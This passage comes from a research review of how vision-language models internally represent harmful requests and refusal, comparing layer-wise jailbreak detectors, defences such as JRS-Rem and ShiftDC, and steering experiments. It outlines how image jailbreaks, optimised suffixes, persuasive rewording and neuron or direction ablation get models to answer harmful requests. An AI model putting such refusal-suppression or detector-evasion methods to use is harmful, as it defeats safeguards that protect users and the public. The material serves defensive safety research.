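| *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* | Accuracy of a linear probe | Harmful requests and visual questions, all with generated images | Over 90% by the fourth layer |
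| *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* | Geometric separation | 100 pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts | Best at layers 14–16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20–22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Gan and colleagues | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Three kinds of attack and three benign datasets | Near 100% on familiar data, but below 80% on at least one dataset at every layer |

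A signal first passes a threshold at the fourth layer, while the strongest signal is at layers 14–16, and both can be true of the same model.

### Why the fourth layer may be too early

Liang and colleagues contrast their fourth-layer result with the tenth layer, which they describe as typical of text-only models. They suggest that the extra visual information makes the concept of safety emerge earlier. But they cite no source for the tenth-layer figure and did not run their probes on text-only inputs. Zhou and colleagues' text-only classifiers passed 95% accuracy within the first few layers, so early separation does not seem to require images.

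The probes may also have learned to recognise questions about visible objects instead of harm. The pictures could make this easier, because each one illustrates its text. A picture of a vehicle, for example, suggests that the input came from the collection of safe questions, even without the words. This could help a probe reach 90% sooner without helping the model recognise harm. Testing on the held-out inputs could not reveal this problem, because they came from the same collections as the training inputs.

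### What nearly identical prompts show

Hua and colleagues tried to remove such cues when they chose layers for their detectors. They used SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with almost the same wording. In an invented example, one prompt asks how to shoot a portrait and the other asks how to shoot a neighbour. They mention no images in this step, so the result concerns harmful text requests.

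They ran both halves of every pair through the model and used three measures to compare the last-token states at each layer. Suppose each state has only two numbers, with the harmless prompts at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the harmful ones at (6, 0) and (6, 2).

- **Margin.** A linear support vector machine finds the widest band that separates the groups. Its width is 2/‖*w*‖, where *w* is the list of the classifier's weights. In the example it is 6. With real data, the method tolerates some points inside the band or on the wrong side, at a penalty.
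- **Silhouette score.** For each prompt, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is the average distance to the other group. The score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all prompts. Each point in the example has *a* = 2 and *b* ≈ 6.16, which gives 0.68. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that a prompt is closer to the wrong group.
- **Distance ratio.** This is the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The averages, (0, 1) and (6, 1), are 6 apart, and every point is 1 away from its group's average, so the ratio is 6.

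Doubling every coordinate of the hidden states would double the margin but leave the other two measures unchanged, so the margin also depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors, which can vary between layers. Hua and colleagues justify using the margin with an error bound that depends on its size relative to the longest vector, but their score does not adjust for vector length.

To combine the three measures, they take a layer's value on each, subtract that measure's median across the layers, and divide by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. They then pass each result through a sigmoid and average the three to get the layer's score. A layer at the median on every measure scores 0.5. The scores rank the layers within one model but do not show how well even the best layer separates the prompts.

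In LLaVA-1.6-7B, layers 16, 15 and 14 scored highest, at 0.799, 0.789 and 0.780. Hua and colleagues describe the best layers as the middle ones. That description fits LLaVA, which has 32 layers, better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose best layers (20–22 of 28) are about three quarters of the way through.

The exact ranking depends on the prompts. These are the top three layers in LLaVA for four other datasets:

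| Prompts | Top three layers |
|---|---|
| Random prompts from Alpaca (benign) and AdvBench (harmful) | 20, 17, 19 |
| AdvBench prompts with the most similar Alpaca prompts | 17, 16, 20 |
| The detectors' own training data, which includes images | 17, 18, 16 |
| XSTest | 18, 16, 17 |

Layer 16 ranked first on the matched pairs, but layer 17 gave a slightly higher detection AUROC. Across all layers, the correlation between the combined score and detection performance was above 0.8. Such a correlation can come largely from the contrast between very weak and fairly good layers, so it is better evidence for a range of layers than for a particular one. For LLaVA, that range is about layers 14 to 20.

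Swapping the matched pairs for random prompts moved the peak to a later layer. This is compatible with the fourth-layer result, because an easy contrast can be detected with over 90% accuracy at layer 4 and still become clearer in later layers.

Hua and colleagues write that layers 0–8 of LLaVA lack the abstraction needed to distinguish safe from unsafe requests, but Liang and colleagues report over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer in tests that included the same model. If both are right, the early probes are detecting topic or format rather than harmfulness. Running those probes on the matched pairs, layer by layer, would test this.

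### When harm turns into words of refusal

HiddenDetect looks for a more specific signal, a hidden state that decodes into refusal words. Early states do not decode into meaningful words, so a probe can find a difference between harmful and harmless requests well before any refusal word stands out.

The layer ranges partly fit this order. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, HiddenDetect's range starts at layer 16, where the matched prompts are best separated. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Hua and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on layers 22–26, starting where the best-separated layers (20–22) end. InternVL3-8B does not fit, because its best-separated layers, also 20–22, are in the middle of its HiddenDetect range of 18–24.

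These ranges are also uncertain. Liang and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B too, but used only layer 24. The two teams either chose different prompts to select layers or applied the selection rule differently. A gap of two or three layers between the geometric peak and the refusal words is within that uncertainty.

### A readable layer may not work on new data

Harmfulness is readable at almost any depth when classifiers are tested on data similar to their training data. The single-layer classifiers of Gan and colleagues worked almost perfectly at nearly every layer of the four models they tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, MiniGPT4-7B and Janus-Pro-7B), including layers that probably encode little more than the format of the input.

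The reported drop below 80% on unfamiliar data for Janus-Pro-7B is harder to interpret. The other three models also generalised poorly. Each dataset contains only attacks or only benign inputs, so the worst-case result is either a low detection rate or a high false positive rate on one dataset. The average across datasets can be much higher, and different layers may fail on different datasets.

A single layer may still contain a general signal of harmfulness. Each classifier was trained on only one attack dataset and one benign dataset, so it could have learned any difference between them. Hua and colleagues trained their KCD detector on three benign and three malicious sources, and it reached an average accuracy of 92.0% on new test data while reading only layer 16 of LLaVA-1.6-7B. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since it covers all the test data together and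 could hide a weak result on one source. But the contrast suggests that broader training data can make up for some of what a single layer seems to lack.

Gan and colleagues also compared ways of choosing several layers for JDJN, their neuron-based detector, again judging each by its worst result across the six datasets. Evenly spaced layers did best in most settings. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, using only the first few layers did much worse. This suggests that early layers can separate familiar data but contain little that carries over to other data, which is further reason to doubt that the fourth-layer probes had detected harm itself. On Janus-Pro, the layers around 20, which they chose based on HiddenDetect's findings, also did badly.

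### Do images delay the signal?

Jiang and colleagues plotted the refusal-word score at every layer for four kinds of harmful input: direct requests in text, direct requests with a matching generated image, jailbreaks in text, and jailbreaks with a generated image. The jailbreaks scored lower than the direct requests throughout, especially in the early and middle layers, and their scores peaked near the end of the model. The jailbreaks with images peaked latest.

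They explain the delay by saying that the model has to combine the picture and the text into one meaning before it can recognise the request behind them. This explanation is plausible, particularly when the harmful phrase appears only in the picture. A text jailbreak that hides its purpose in a story would require a similar step. The delay would also matter for detection, because HiddenDetect ignores the last two layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B and could miss part of a signal that peaks there.

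However, the direct requests with matching images kept a strong refusal signal, as the text-only requests did, which does not fit the idea that images in general delay or suppress the signal. The further delay that Jiang and colleagues attribute to images appears in the jailbreaks, where the typed wording may have changed along with the image. Wei and colleagues raised the same objection to comparisons of attack success.

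The layer of the peak is also a poor measure of delay. Suppose a direct request scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 at layers 10, 20 and 30, and a jailbreak scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The peak moves from layer 20 to layer 30 because the signal weakens most at layer 20, not because it starts later. Jiang and colleagues found that the signal was weaker as well as later, so weakening alone could explain the later peak. Liang and colleagues' probes gave jailbreaks lower probabilities than openly unsafe requests, which also suggests weakening.

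HiddenDetect's test without its selected layers seems to offer better evidence that images cause a delay. Using mostly early layers, the detector still did somewhat better than guessing on FigStep's typed questions but not on its images, which suggests that harmfulness becomes readable at earlier layers when the request is typed. But the benign inputs in both tests were MM-Vet questions, which come with images, while the typed attacks had none. That difference alone might explain the better result on typed questions.

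An image can mislead a learned detector. When Gan and colleagues trained JDJN with text-only prompts as the benign examples, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of MM-Vet questions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they used MM-Vet questions as the benign examples instead, it flagged none of the held-out questions. They suspect that the first version had partly learned to detect whether an image was present.

A fair test of the delay would keep both the wording and the presence of an image constant. It could start from pairs of phrases such as "Steps to forge a prescription" and "Steps to renew a prescription", and present each phrase in two ways:

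| | Harmful phrase | Harmless phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | "Forge" in the typed request, next to a blank picture | "Renew" in the typed request, next to the same blank picture |
| Drawn | "Forge" in the picture, with a neutral typed request | "Renew" in the picture, with the same neutral request |

At each layer, researchers would compare the harmful and harmless versions within each row, using both the refusal-word score and a probe tested on held-out pairs. If images delay the signal, harmful and harmless versions should separate at a later layer when the phrase is drawn than when it is typed. The first layer where they separate reliably would be more informative than the layer where separation peaks. Researchers would also need to ask the model to copy out the drawn phrase, because a model that cannot read it would produce a weak signal for reasons unrelated to safety. Illustrations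 without text would need their own matched pairs. None of the four studies includes this comparison.

### Does a late signal make attacks succeed?

Jiang and colleagues also report that a later peak layer for the refusal signal correlates strongly with a higher attack success rate. They conclude that adding an image weakens early detection and so increases attack success. They give no correlation coefficient, and their evidence is the plot of the four kinds of input.

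A correlation across so few groups is easy to obtain. Suppose the signal peaks at layer 20 for direct requests, which succeed 5% of the time, at layer 24 for text jailbreaks, which succeed 40% of the time, and at layer 27 for image jailbreaks, which succeed 60% of the time. The correlation is above 0.99, yet within each group, inputs with a late peak might succeed no more often than inputs with an early one. A jailbreak's disguised wording could cause both the late peak and the harmful answer, without one causing the other. The signal's strength could also be the cause, since it changes along with the timing.

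Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the weights of the selected layers in LLaVA-1.6-7B by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted how many harmless questions with alarming words the model rejected. They paired every question with the same harmless image.

| Scaling factor | Layers 16–22 | Layers 23–29 | Layers 16–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| 1.2 | 39 | 44 | 49 |

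The increase suggests that these layers affect refusal, although the experiment did not scale layers outside the range for comparison. It also does not test timing, because stronger weights do not make the signal appear earlier. If an early signal were especially important for refusal, scaling layers 16–22 might have had the larger effect. Scaling layers 23–29 produced more rejections, but only by three to five questions.

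Researchers could first compare successful and failed attempts from a single attack method, matched on the strength of the signal. If timing matters, the signal should still peak later in the successful ones. A causal test would have to change the layer at which the signal appears, for example by adding a refusal signal of the same size to successful image jailbreaks at layer 12 in one run and at layer 24 in another. If the delay explains the jailbreaks, the earlier addition should produce more refusals. The test would also need a control that adds a random vector of the same size at each layer, because a change at layer 12 passes through more of the model and could disrupt the answer for that reason alone.

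## Is harm in images represented like harm in text?

Some models refuse a harmful typed request but answer it when it comes with a picture, even a blank one. Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES, a set of 750 openly harmful requests with matching pictures, and found that adding a blank image raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The image could make the request look safer, so that the model no longer recognises the harm. It could move the hidden state into a region where the language model's text-only safety training has no effect. Or the model could still recognise the harm but end up in a state where it does not refuse, which is the explanation Wei and colleagues favour. These explanations predict different things about the hidden states:

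| Explanation | Do the hidden states separate harmful from benign requests with images? | Does pushing a state along a refusal direction learned from text cause a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The request looks safer | Poorly | Yes |
| Safety training has no effect there | Not with a detector trained on text | No |
| The model recognises harm but does not refuse | Yes | Yes |

### Measuring what the image changes

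Wei and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B using requests whose typed text was openly harmful. They sorted 7,290 harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered, and compared them with 3,000 benign inputs. In the middle and deep layers of all three models, linear probes almost perfectly separated the harmful inputs the model refused, the harmful inputs it answered, and the benign inputs.

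The gap between benign inputs and the harmful inputs that the model answered is the main evidence that the model still detects the harm. However, the benign inputs came from LLaVA's instruction-training data and the harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, so the probes may have partly detected the source. Wei and colleagues also found that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, such as a reminder that hacking is illegal. But their keyword list includes general phrases such as "please note that", and a warning at the end of an answer does not show that the model had detected the harm before it started answering.

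To isolate the effect of the image, they subtract the last-token state for the text alone from the state for the text with the image. The difference, Δ*h*, includes everything the picture contributes, such as information about its subject. They therefore measure only the part that points from refusing towards answering:

*d* = (*μ*_answered − *μ*_refused) / ‖*μ*_answered − *μ*_refused‖

*s* = Δ*h* · *d*

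Each *μ* is the average state of one group of harmful inputs. The vector *d* is the jailbreak direction, and *s* is the jailbreak-related shift.

In the invented example from the first section, refused requests centre on (4, 4) and answered ones on (4, −2), so *d* is (0, −1). Suppose a request has the state (4, 4) as text alone and (7, 0) with an image. Then Δ*h* is (3, −4) and *s* is 4. Dividing *s* by the length of Δ*h*, which is 5, gives a normalised shift of 0.8. A value near 0 would mean the image moved the state, but not towards answering.

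In the real models, the normalised shift tended to be above 0.3 for answered harmful inputs and below 0.1 for benign ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift and attack success both rose as Wei and colleagues removed noise from the pictures. They also compared five pictures for each HADES request. The pictures that matched the text more closely, as measured by CLIP, produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. The typed request was the same for all five pictures, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

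### Removing the shift

Wei and colleagues used this to build a defence, JRS-Rem, which subtracts *s* · *d* from the state whenever the normalised shift exceeds 0.2. In the example, (7, 0) becomes (7, 4). The state keeps the image's sideways movement of 3, but its position along the jailbreak direction returns to where it was without the image.

The direction for each model was computed from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES inputs. The table gives attack success rates before and after the defence for pictures that combine an illustration with harmful keywords. In the "pictured harm" columns, the typed text is harmless and only the picture conveys the harm.

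| Model | HADES, typed harm | MM-SafetyBench, typed harm | HADES, pictured harm | MM-SafetyBench, pictured harm | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 67.0% → 35.3% | 67.2% → 19.1% | 32.1 → 31.6 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 66.8% → 9.2% | 62.3% → 12.9% | 35.0 → 35.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 67.7% → 3.6% | 47.7% → 12.6% | 39.5 → 38.3 |

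Scores on two other general benchmarks, ScienceQA and MME, did not change for these three models. ScienceQA, MME and MM-Vet were not designed to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, so the defence could still increase those refusals.

The direction affects behaviour. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing an equally large component along a random direction left attack success on HADES at 84.2%. When Wei and colleagues added a typical jailbreak-related shift to requests that the model had refused, it answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% when the shift was along a random direction. Directions computed from MM-SafetyBench or from RedTeam2K, another set of harmful requests, defended against HADES almost as well as the direction computed from HADES itself. But these experiments do not test whether the model had recognised the harm, since a direction that controls answering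 could exist whether or not it had.

The results for pictured harm are harder to explain. The typed text is harmless and would not cause a refusal by itself, so moving the state back to its text-only position cannot restore one. The vague typed request may already be close to refusal, or the edit may prevent the model from using the picture properly. Failure to use the picture would also lower the attack success rate, because Wei and colleagues count any answer not judged harmful as a refusal.

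The problem is also much smaller in some newer models. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the HADES inputs with typed harm.

### Does the image make a request look safer?

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared inputs containing a picture with versions that replaced the picture with a caption, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Linear probes on the middle layers separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for inputs with captions, but only about 65% for inputs with pictures.

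Probes trained on the caption versions did even worse on pictures, with about 60% accuracy. They labelled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. The picture shifted the hidden state further towards the "safe" side in successful attacks than in failed ones. The cosine similarity between this shift and the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 in successful attacks and below 0.2 in failed ones.

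That similarity does not prove that the model no longer represents the harm. If the model refuses many of the unsafe text requests, the direction between safe and unsafe text mixes harmfulness with refusal, as in the invented example. A shift towards the "safe" side can therefore be a shift away from refusal.

The probes trained directly on picture inputs are stronger evidence, because they were free to use any direction in the hidden states and still performed poorly. Liang and colleagues' probes passed 90% on inputs with images, but the harm in their requests was explicit in the typed text. Wei and colleagues point out that the evidence for the "looks safer" account comes mainly from harm shown in pictures. A model may recognise typed harm when an image is present and still miss harm that it has to infer from a picture.

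ShiftDC, a defence built by Zou and colleagues, removes the part of the image's effect that points towards safe text. Wei and colleagues tested it alongside another defence, JRS-Rem, on typed harm from HADES. ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA from 84.9% to 72.9%, while JRS-Rem lowered it to 12.4%. This suggests that, for typed harm on LLaVA, the image making a request look safer accounts for only a small part of the attacks' success. On ShareGPT4V-7B, the rate fell from 71.7% to 26.5% with ShiftDC and to 2.1% with JRS-Rem. JRS-Rem had an advantage, though, because its direction came from image inputs that the same model had refused or answered.

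### Does safety training still work on image inputs?

An earlier explanation is based on the gap between text and image representations. According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), adding an image moves the hidden states away from the distribution the language model was optimised for, and the model's safety abilities do not carry over. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap between image and text embeddings were more likely to respond unsafely. This is a correlation across models, and the models may also differ in other ways.

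Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested whether the refusal mechanism still works when the input includes an image. They computed a direction from safe text requests to harmful text requests that the model refused. They then pushed the hidden states of 20 safe inputs with images along this direction and found the smallest push that made the model refuse each one. They used the median push as the refusal boundary for inputs with images, and set a separate boundary for text in the same way.

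On 50 safe inputs with images, a push of that size caused refusals in 68% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. A push in the opposite direction caused refusals in 0% to 8% of cases, and one at a right angle in 0% to 18%. The high refusal rates are partly expected, because the median is by definition enough for about half of the inputs used to set it. The low rates in the other directions are more informative, and they rule out the strict claim that text-based safety training has no effect on image inputs.

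Zhang and colleagues then measured how many harmful requests crossed the boundary without any push. They used 972 MM-SafetyBench requests, each in a text-only version and a version with an image:

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Past the boundary, text only | Past the boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | about 0% |
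| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The share of inputs past the boundary roughly follows the refusal rate, both across models and between text and images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism is intact but most image inputs do not reach it. This revised account is plausible, but only the direction carries over from text. The distance to the boundary was re-estimated for images, so the boundary may have moved.

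They also argue that the models understood the requests, because when the models did not refuse, most of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful intent. But a model can explain how to do something without detecting that it is dangerous. Their boundary has the same limitation as the direction used by Zou and colleagues, since it contrasts benign requests with refused ones. An input can fall short of the boundary because the model did not detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but did not refuse.

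Refusals drop in closed commercial models as well as in small open ones. On the same requests, adding images lowered the refusal rate from 83.0% to 57.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cause is the same, because they don't have access to these models' hidden states.

### Typed harm and pictured harm in newer models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful intents, varying the typed request and the image separately. When the typed request was openly harmful, adding an image usually had little effect on how often models refused. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of these requests as text alone and 98.1% with a harmful image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, with its refusal rate falling from 90.7% to 76.9%.

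Results were much less consistent when the typed request was a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the image was a harmful picture, and between 62% and 100% when it contained the harmful request as text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the requests with harmful pictures and 89.2% of those with written requests in the image. The models seem to recognise harm more reliably when it is written, although a written phrase is less ambiguous than a picture.

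Li and colleagues also searched for the neurons behind these refusals. They first used probes to find neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. They then set each of these neurons to its average value on safe inputs and checked whether refusal became less likely. Finally, they disabled the confirmed neurons and repeated the search to find backup neurons that had been inactive.

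For typed requests, this procedure found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on data like that used in the search. For pictures paired with the same neutral request, it found between 0 and 9 neurons, and disabling them had no consistent effect. In a separate analysis, about 5 directions captured text safety, but visual safety required at least 50.

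The models may still represent visual harm. A signal spread over thousands of neurons could be too weak in each one to pass the test, but a probe that sums across them could still detect it. The result does suggest that a detector built around a few text-derived directions could miss much of what the model represents about pictures. CARE's separate image and text subspaces also address this concern.

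Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found more overlap, reporting that safety neurons overlap moderately across languages and types of input. In Qwen3-VL-8B, disabling the neurons they selected raised attack success from 30.7% to 51.2% when the harm was mainly in the image and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. However, they selected from the most active 3% of neurons in each feed-forward layer, excluding those that were also highly active on benign inputs. Such a large set can include weak, widely spread signals that Li and colleagues' test of individual neurons would miss.

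*One Anchor for All* (2026) keeps only neurons that respond both to risks mainly in images and to risks mainly in text. This helps find shared neurons, but it cannot show how much of the safety mechanism is shared.

### Can one detector cover text, images and sound?

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer where inputs with the same meaning have the most similar hidden states. To choose this layer for images, it compares pictures with their captions. Each layer's score is the average cosine similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs. In Molmo-7B, the score was highest at layer 22 of 28. A small neural network then classifies the input as harmful or harmless from the chosen layer's hidden states, averaged over all positions.

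The evidence for transfer is strongest across languages. Verma and colleagues trained a classifier on about half of 73 languages, including 20 artificial ones such as base64 encoding. Its average accuracy on translated test sets was 81.9% in the languages it had not seen, compared with 84.9% over all 73. This test used Llama-3.3-70B, a text-only model much larger than most in this field.

For images and audio, they trained new classifiers on examples of each kind, using different models. The image classifier detected an average of 95.4% of harmful inputs across six test sets, and the audio classifier detected 91.1% of a set of harmful spoken requests. These results show that harmfulness can be detected in each modality, but not that the models represent it the same way across modalities. Testing that requires training a classifier on text and applying it to images in the same model. Zou and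 colleagues did this with their probes, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 60%.

The image results also need caution. The six test sets consist of harmful inputs, and Verma and colleagues give no false positive rate for ordinary questions with images. Some of the training data came from JailbreakV-28K, which includes attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, two of the six test sets. A later study, *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), adapted OmniGuard to three models that accept text, images and sound, but again trained it on harmful image and audio data.

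### When neither input is harmful alone

Compositional harm arises only when a model combines an innocent image with innocent text. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a bucket labelled "bleach" and asks, "Can I top this up with ammonia?" The photo is innocent, and so is the question in other contexts, but mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic gas.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark for this kind of case. It tests integration of the image with the text, knowledge of relevant facts and norms, and reasoning about consequences. In the example, the model has to connect "this" with the bucket, recall what happens when the liquids mix, and infer that the user could get hurt.

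Checking the image and the text separately cannot solve the problem. Consider all four combinations of two bucket labels and two questions:

| Bucket in the photo | "Top this up with bleach?" | "Top this up with ammonia?" |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | Harmless | Harmful |
| Ammonia | Harmful | Harmless |

Suppose a detector scores the photo and the question separately, then adds the two scores. The two harmful combinations contain the same photos and questions as the two harmless ones, so the two harmful scores add up to the same total as the two harmless scores. No threshold can therefore separate the harmful combinations from the harmless ones.

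A detector that reads the last-token state could succeed, because the model may already have combined the photo and the question by then. But if the model has not learned that the mixture is dangerous, or identifies the danger only while generating its answer, the state before the first word may contain no sign of harm.

OmniGuard's closest evidence comes from VLSBench, which pairs harmful images with seemingly harmless questions. OmniGuard detected 92.2% of these inputs, which shows that a detector can use visual information when the typed text contains little sign of harm. This does not settle the SIUO case, because in VLSBench the image alone may reveal the harm.

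A test like the bleach example would need all four combinations, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising a particular photo or question. Replacing the photo with a caption would help explain failures. If a probe detected the harm with the caption but not with the photo, the model would probably have trouble reading the image or connecting it with the text. If the probe failed with both, the model might lack the necessary knowledge or reasoning.

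## Does recognising harm make the model refuse?

A detector works if harmful and benign requests produce different hidden states, whether or not the model's refusals depend on that difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that text-only models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction and the coming refusal along another, so a model can recognise harm and still answer. Here, "recognise" means only that the hidden state lies on the harmful side of some boundary. They changed hidden states as well as reading them, because a detector's accuracy alone cannot show what the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

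### Why a direction can predict harm and have no effect

In the invented example from the first section, benign requests centre on (1, 1), refused harmful requests on (4, 4) and answered harmful requests on (4, −2). Suppose the later layers use only the second number and produce a refusal whenever it is above 2.5. A probe that reads the first number detects every harmful request, but changing that number does not affect whether the model refuses. A refused request moved from (4, 4) to (1, 4) is still refused, and a benign request moved from (1, 1) to (4, 1) is still answered.

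The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Subtracting the state of a benign request from that of a refused harmful request gives (3, 3). Adding this vector to a benign state gives (4, 4), and the model refuses. A researcher who had named the vector "harmfulness" would wrongly conclude that harmfulness causes refusal, when only the second number caused it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. An experiment with colours shows how large the gap between decoding and use can be in vision-language models. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers added colour directions to the hidden states of three models to make the models report the wrong colour for things in photographs. Directions from ordinary linear probes worked in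 3.7% of attempts on two of the models and 61.1% on the third. Directions based on the centres of the colour groups worked in at least 84.7% on all three.

To test whether a direction *v* of length 1 affects behaviour, researchers either add a multiple of it to the hidden state or remove the state's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*  or  *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

They then count refusals and compare the count with the one produced by a random direction of the same size. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies refusals of unanswerable questions about images, adds a second control: a direction computed in the usual way but with shuffled labels. This shows how much of the effect comes from the procedure itself.

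Removing a direction can also leave some of the signal behind. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found, trained a new probe on the altered states, and recovered the original accuracy in every case. Shah and colleagues saw much the same with their harm probes. If a model keeps refusing after such a removal, it may be using what is left of the signal. When Jiang removed directions repeatedly and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of equal size, representations that had seemed to have no effect turned out to account for most of the task performance. The layer where a property was easiest to read was never the layer where removing it did the most damage, so the best layer for a detector may not be the best place to intervene.

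### Two positions in text-only models

When Zhao and colleagues left out the fixed markers that follow the user's request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% on Llama2-chat-7B, from 96% to 59% on Llama3-Instruct-8B and from 98% to 81% on Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The models had read the whole request with or without the markers, which suggested that part of the refusal forms only at the markers.

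They therefore compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the last-token state, which comes after the markers. At each position and layer, they averaged the states of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones, then scored new requests by which average they resembled more:

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*_refused harmful) − cos(*h*, *μ*_answered harmless)

Harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused make it possible to tell whether the hidden states group by harmfulness or by refusal. At the end of the request, the answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores and the refused harmless ones mostly had negative scores, so the states grouped by harmfulness. At the final position, the scores of both kinds switched sign, and the states grouped by refusal.

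Subtracting average hidden states at the two positions gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. The harmfulness directions also differed more between risk categories than the refusal directions did. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make the model refuse them. On Llama3, at the best layer, the model refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

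To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No", so that "No", which sounds like a refusal, was the correct reply to a harmless request. On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

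This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. A direction that makes "No" more likely after any question would hide a change in that judgement. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is hard to explain as a judgement that the requests had become harmful.

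Later work on text-only models supports the separation but limits its scope:

- In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first but none in a repeat that matched the size of the change and included a random direction.
- *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth in Llama-3.1-8B and that they diverge most in late layers.
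- In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction at a single layer substantially lowered refusals of 200 jailbreak prompts that the model would normally refuse.

The last result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that their harmfulness direction could also cause refusals, because recognising harm can contribute to a refusal without guaranteeing one.

### How often a model recognises harm and still answers

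Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the end of the request into a detector. They averaged it over all layers and flagged any request with a positive result. The table gives the share of harmful requests flagged, counting only requests that the model had answered:

| Type of request | Llama2 | Llama3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| With an optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
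| Reworded to persuade the model | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Inside a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

Llama2 answered the plain requests even though nearly all of them had a hidden state on the harmful side. On Qwen2, just over half of the answered plain requests had such a state. Persuasive rewording seems to work on Llama2 largely by making the request look harmless, while suffixes seem to suppress the refusal. The exact shares depend on the cut-off, which Zhao and colleagues set at zero without tuning, so a better detector might find a signal in some of the missed requests.

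Their fine-tuning experiment separates recognition from behaviour more directly. They trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

Detectors that read the last-token state can still recognise harmful requests that the model answers, even though Zhao and colleagues found that these states group by whether the model refuses. Grouping reflects only the largest differences between states, and a probe can use a smaller one. In vision-language models, Wei and colleagues' probes separated answered harmful inputs from benign ones at the final position.

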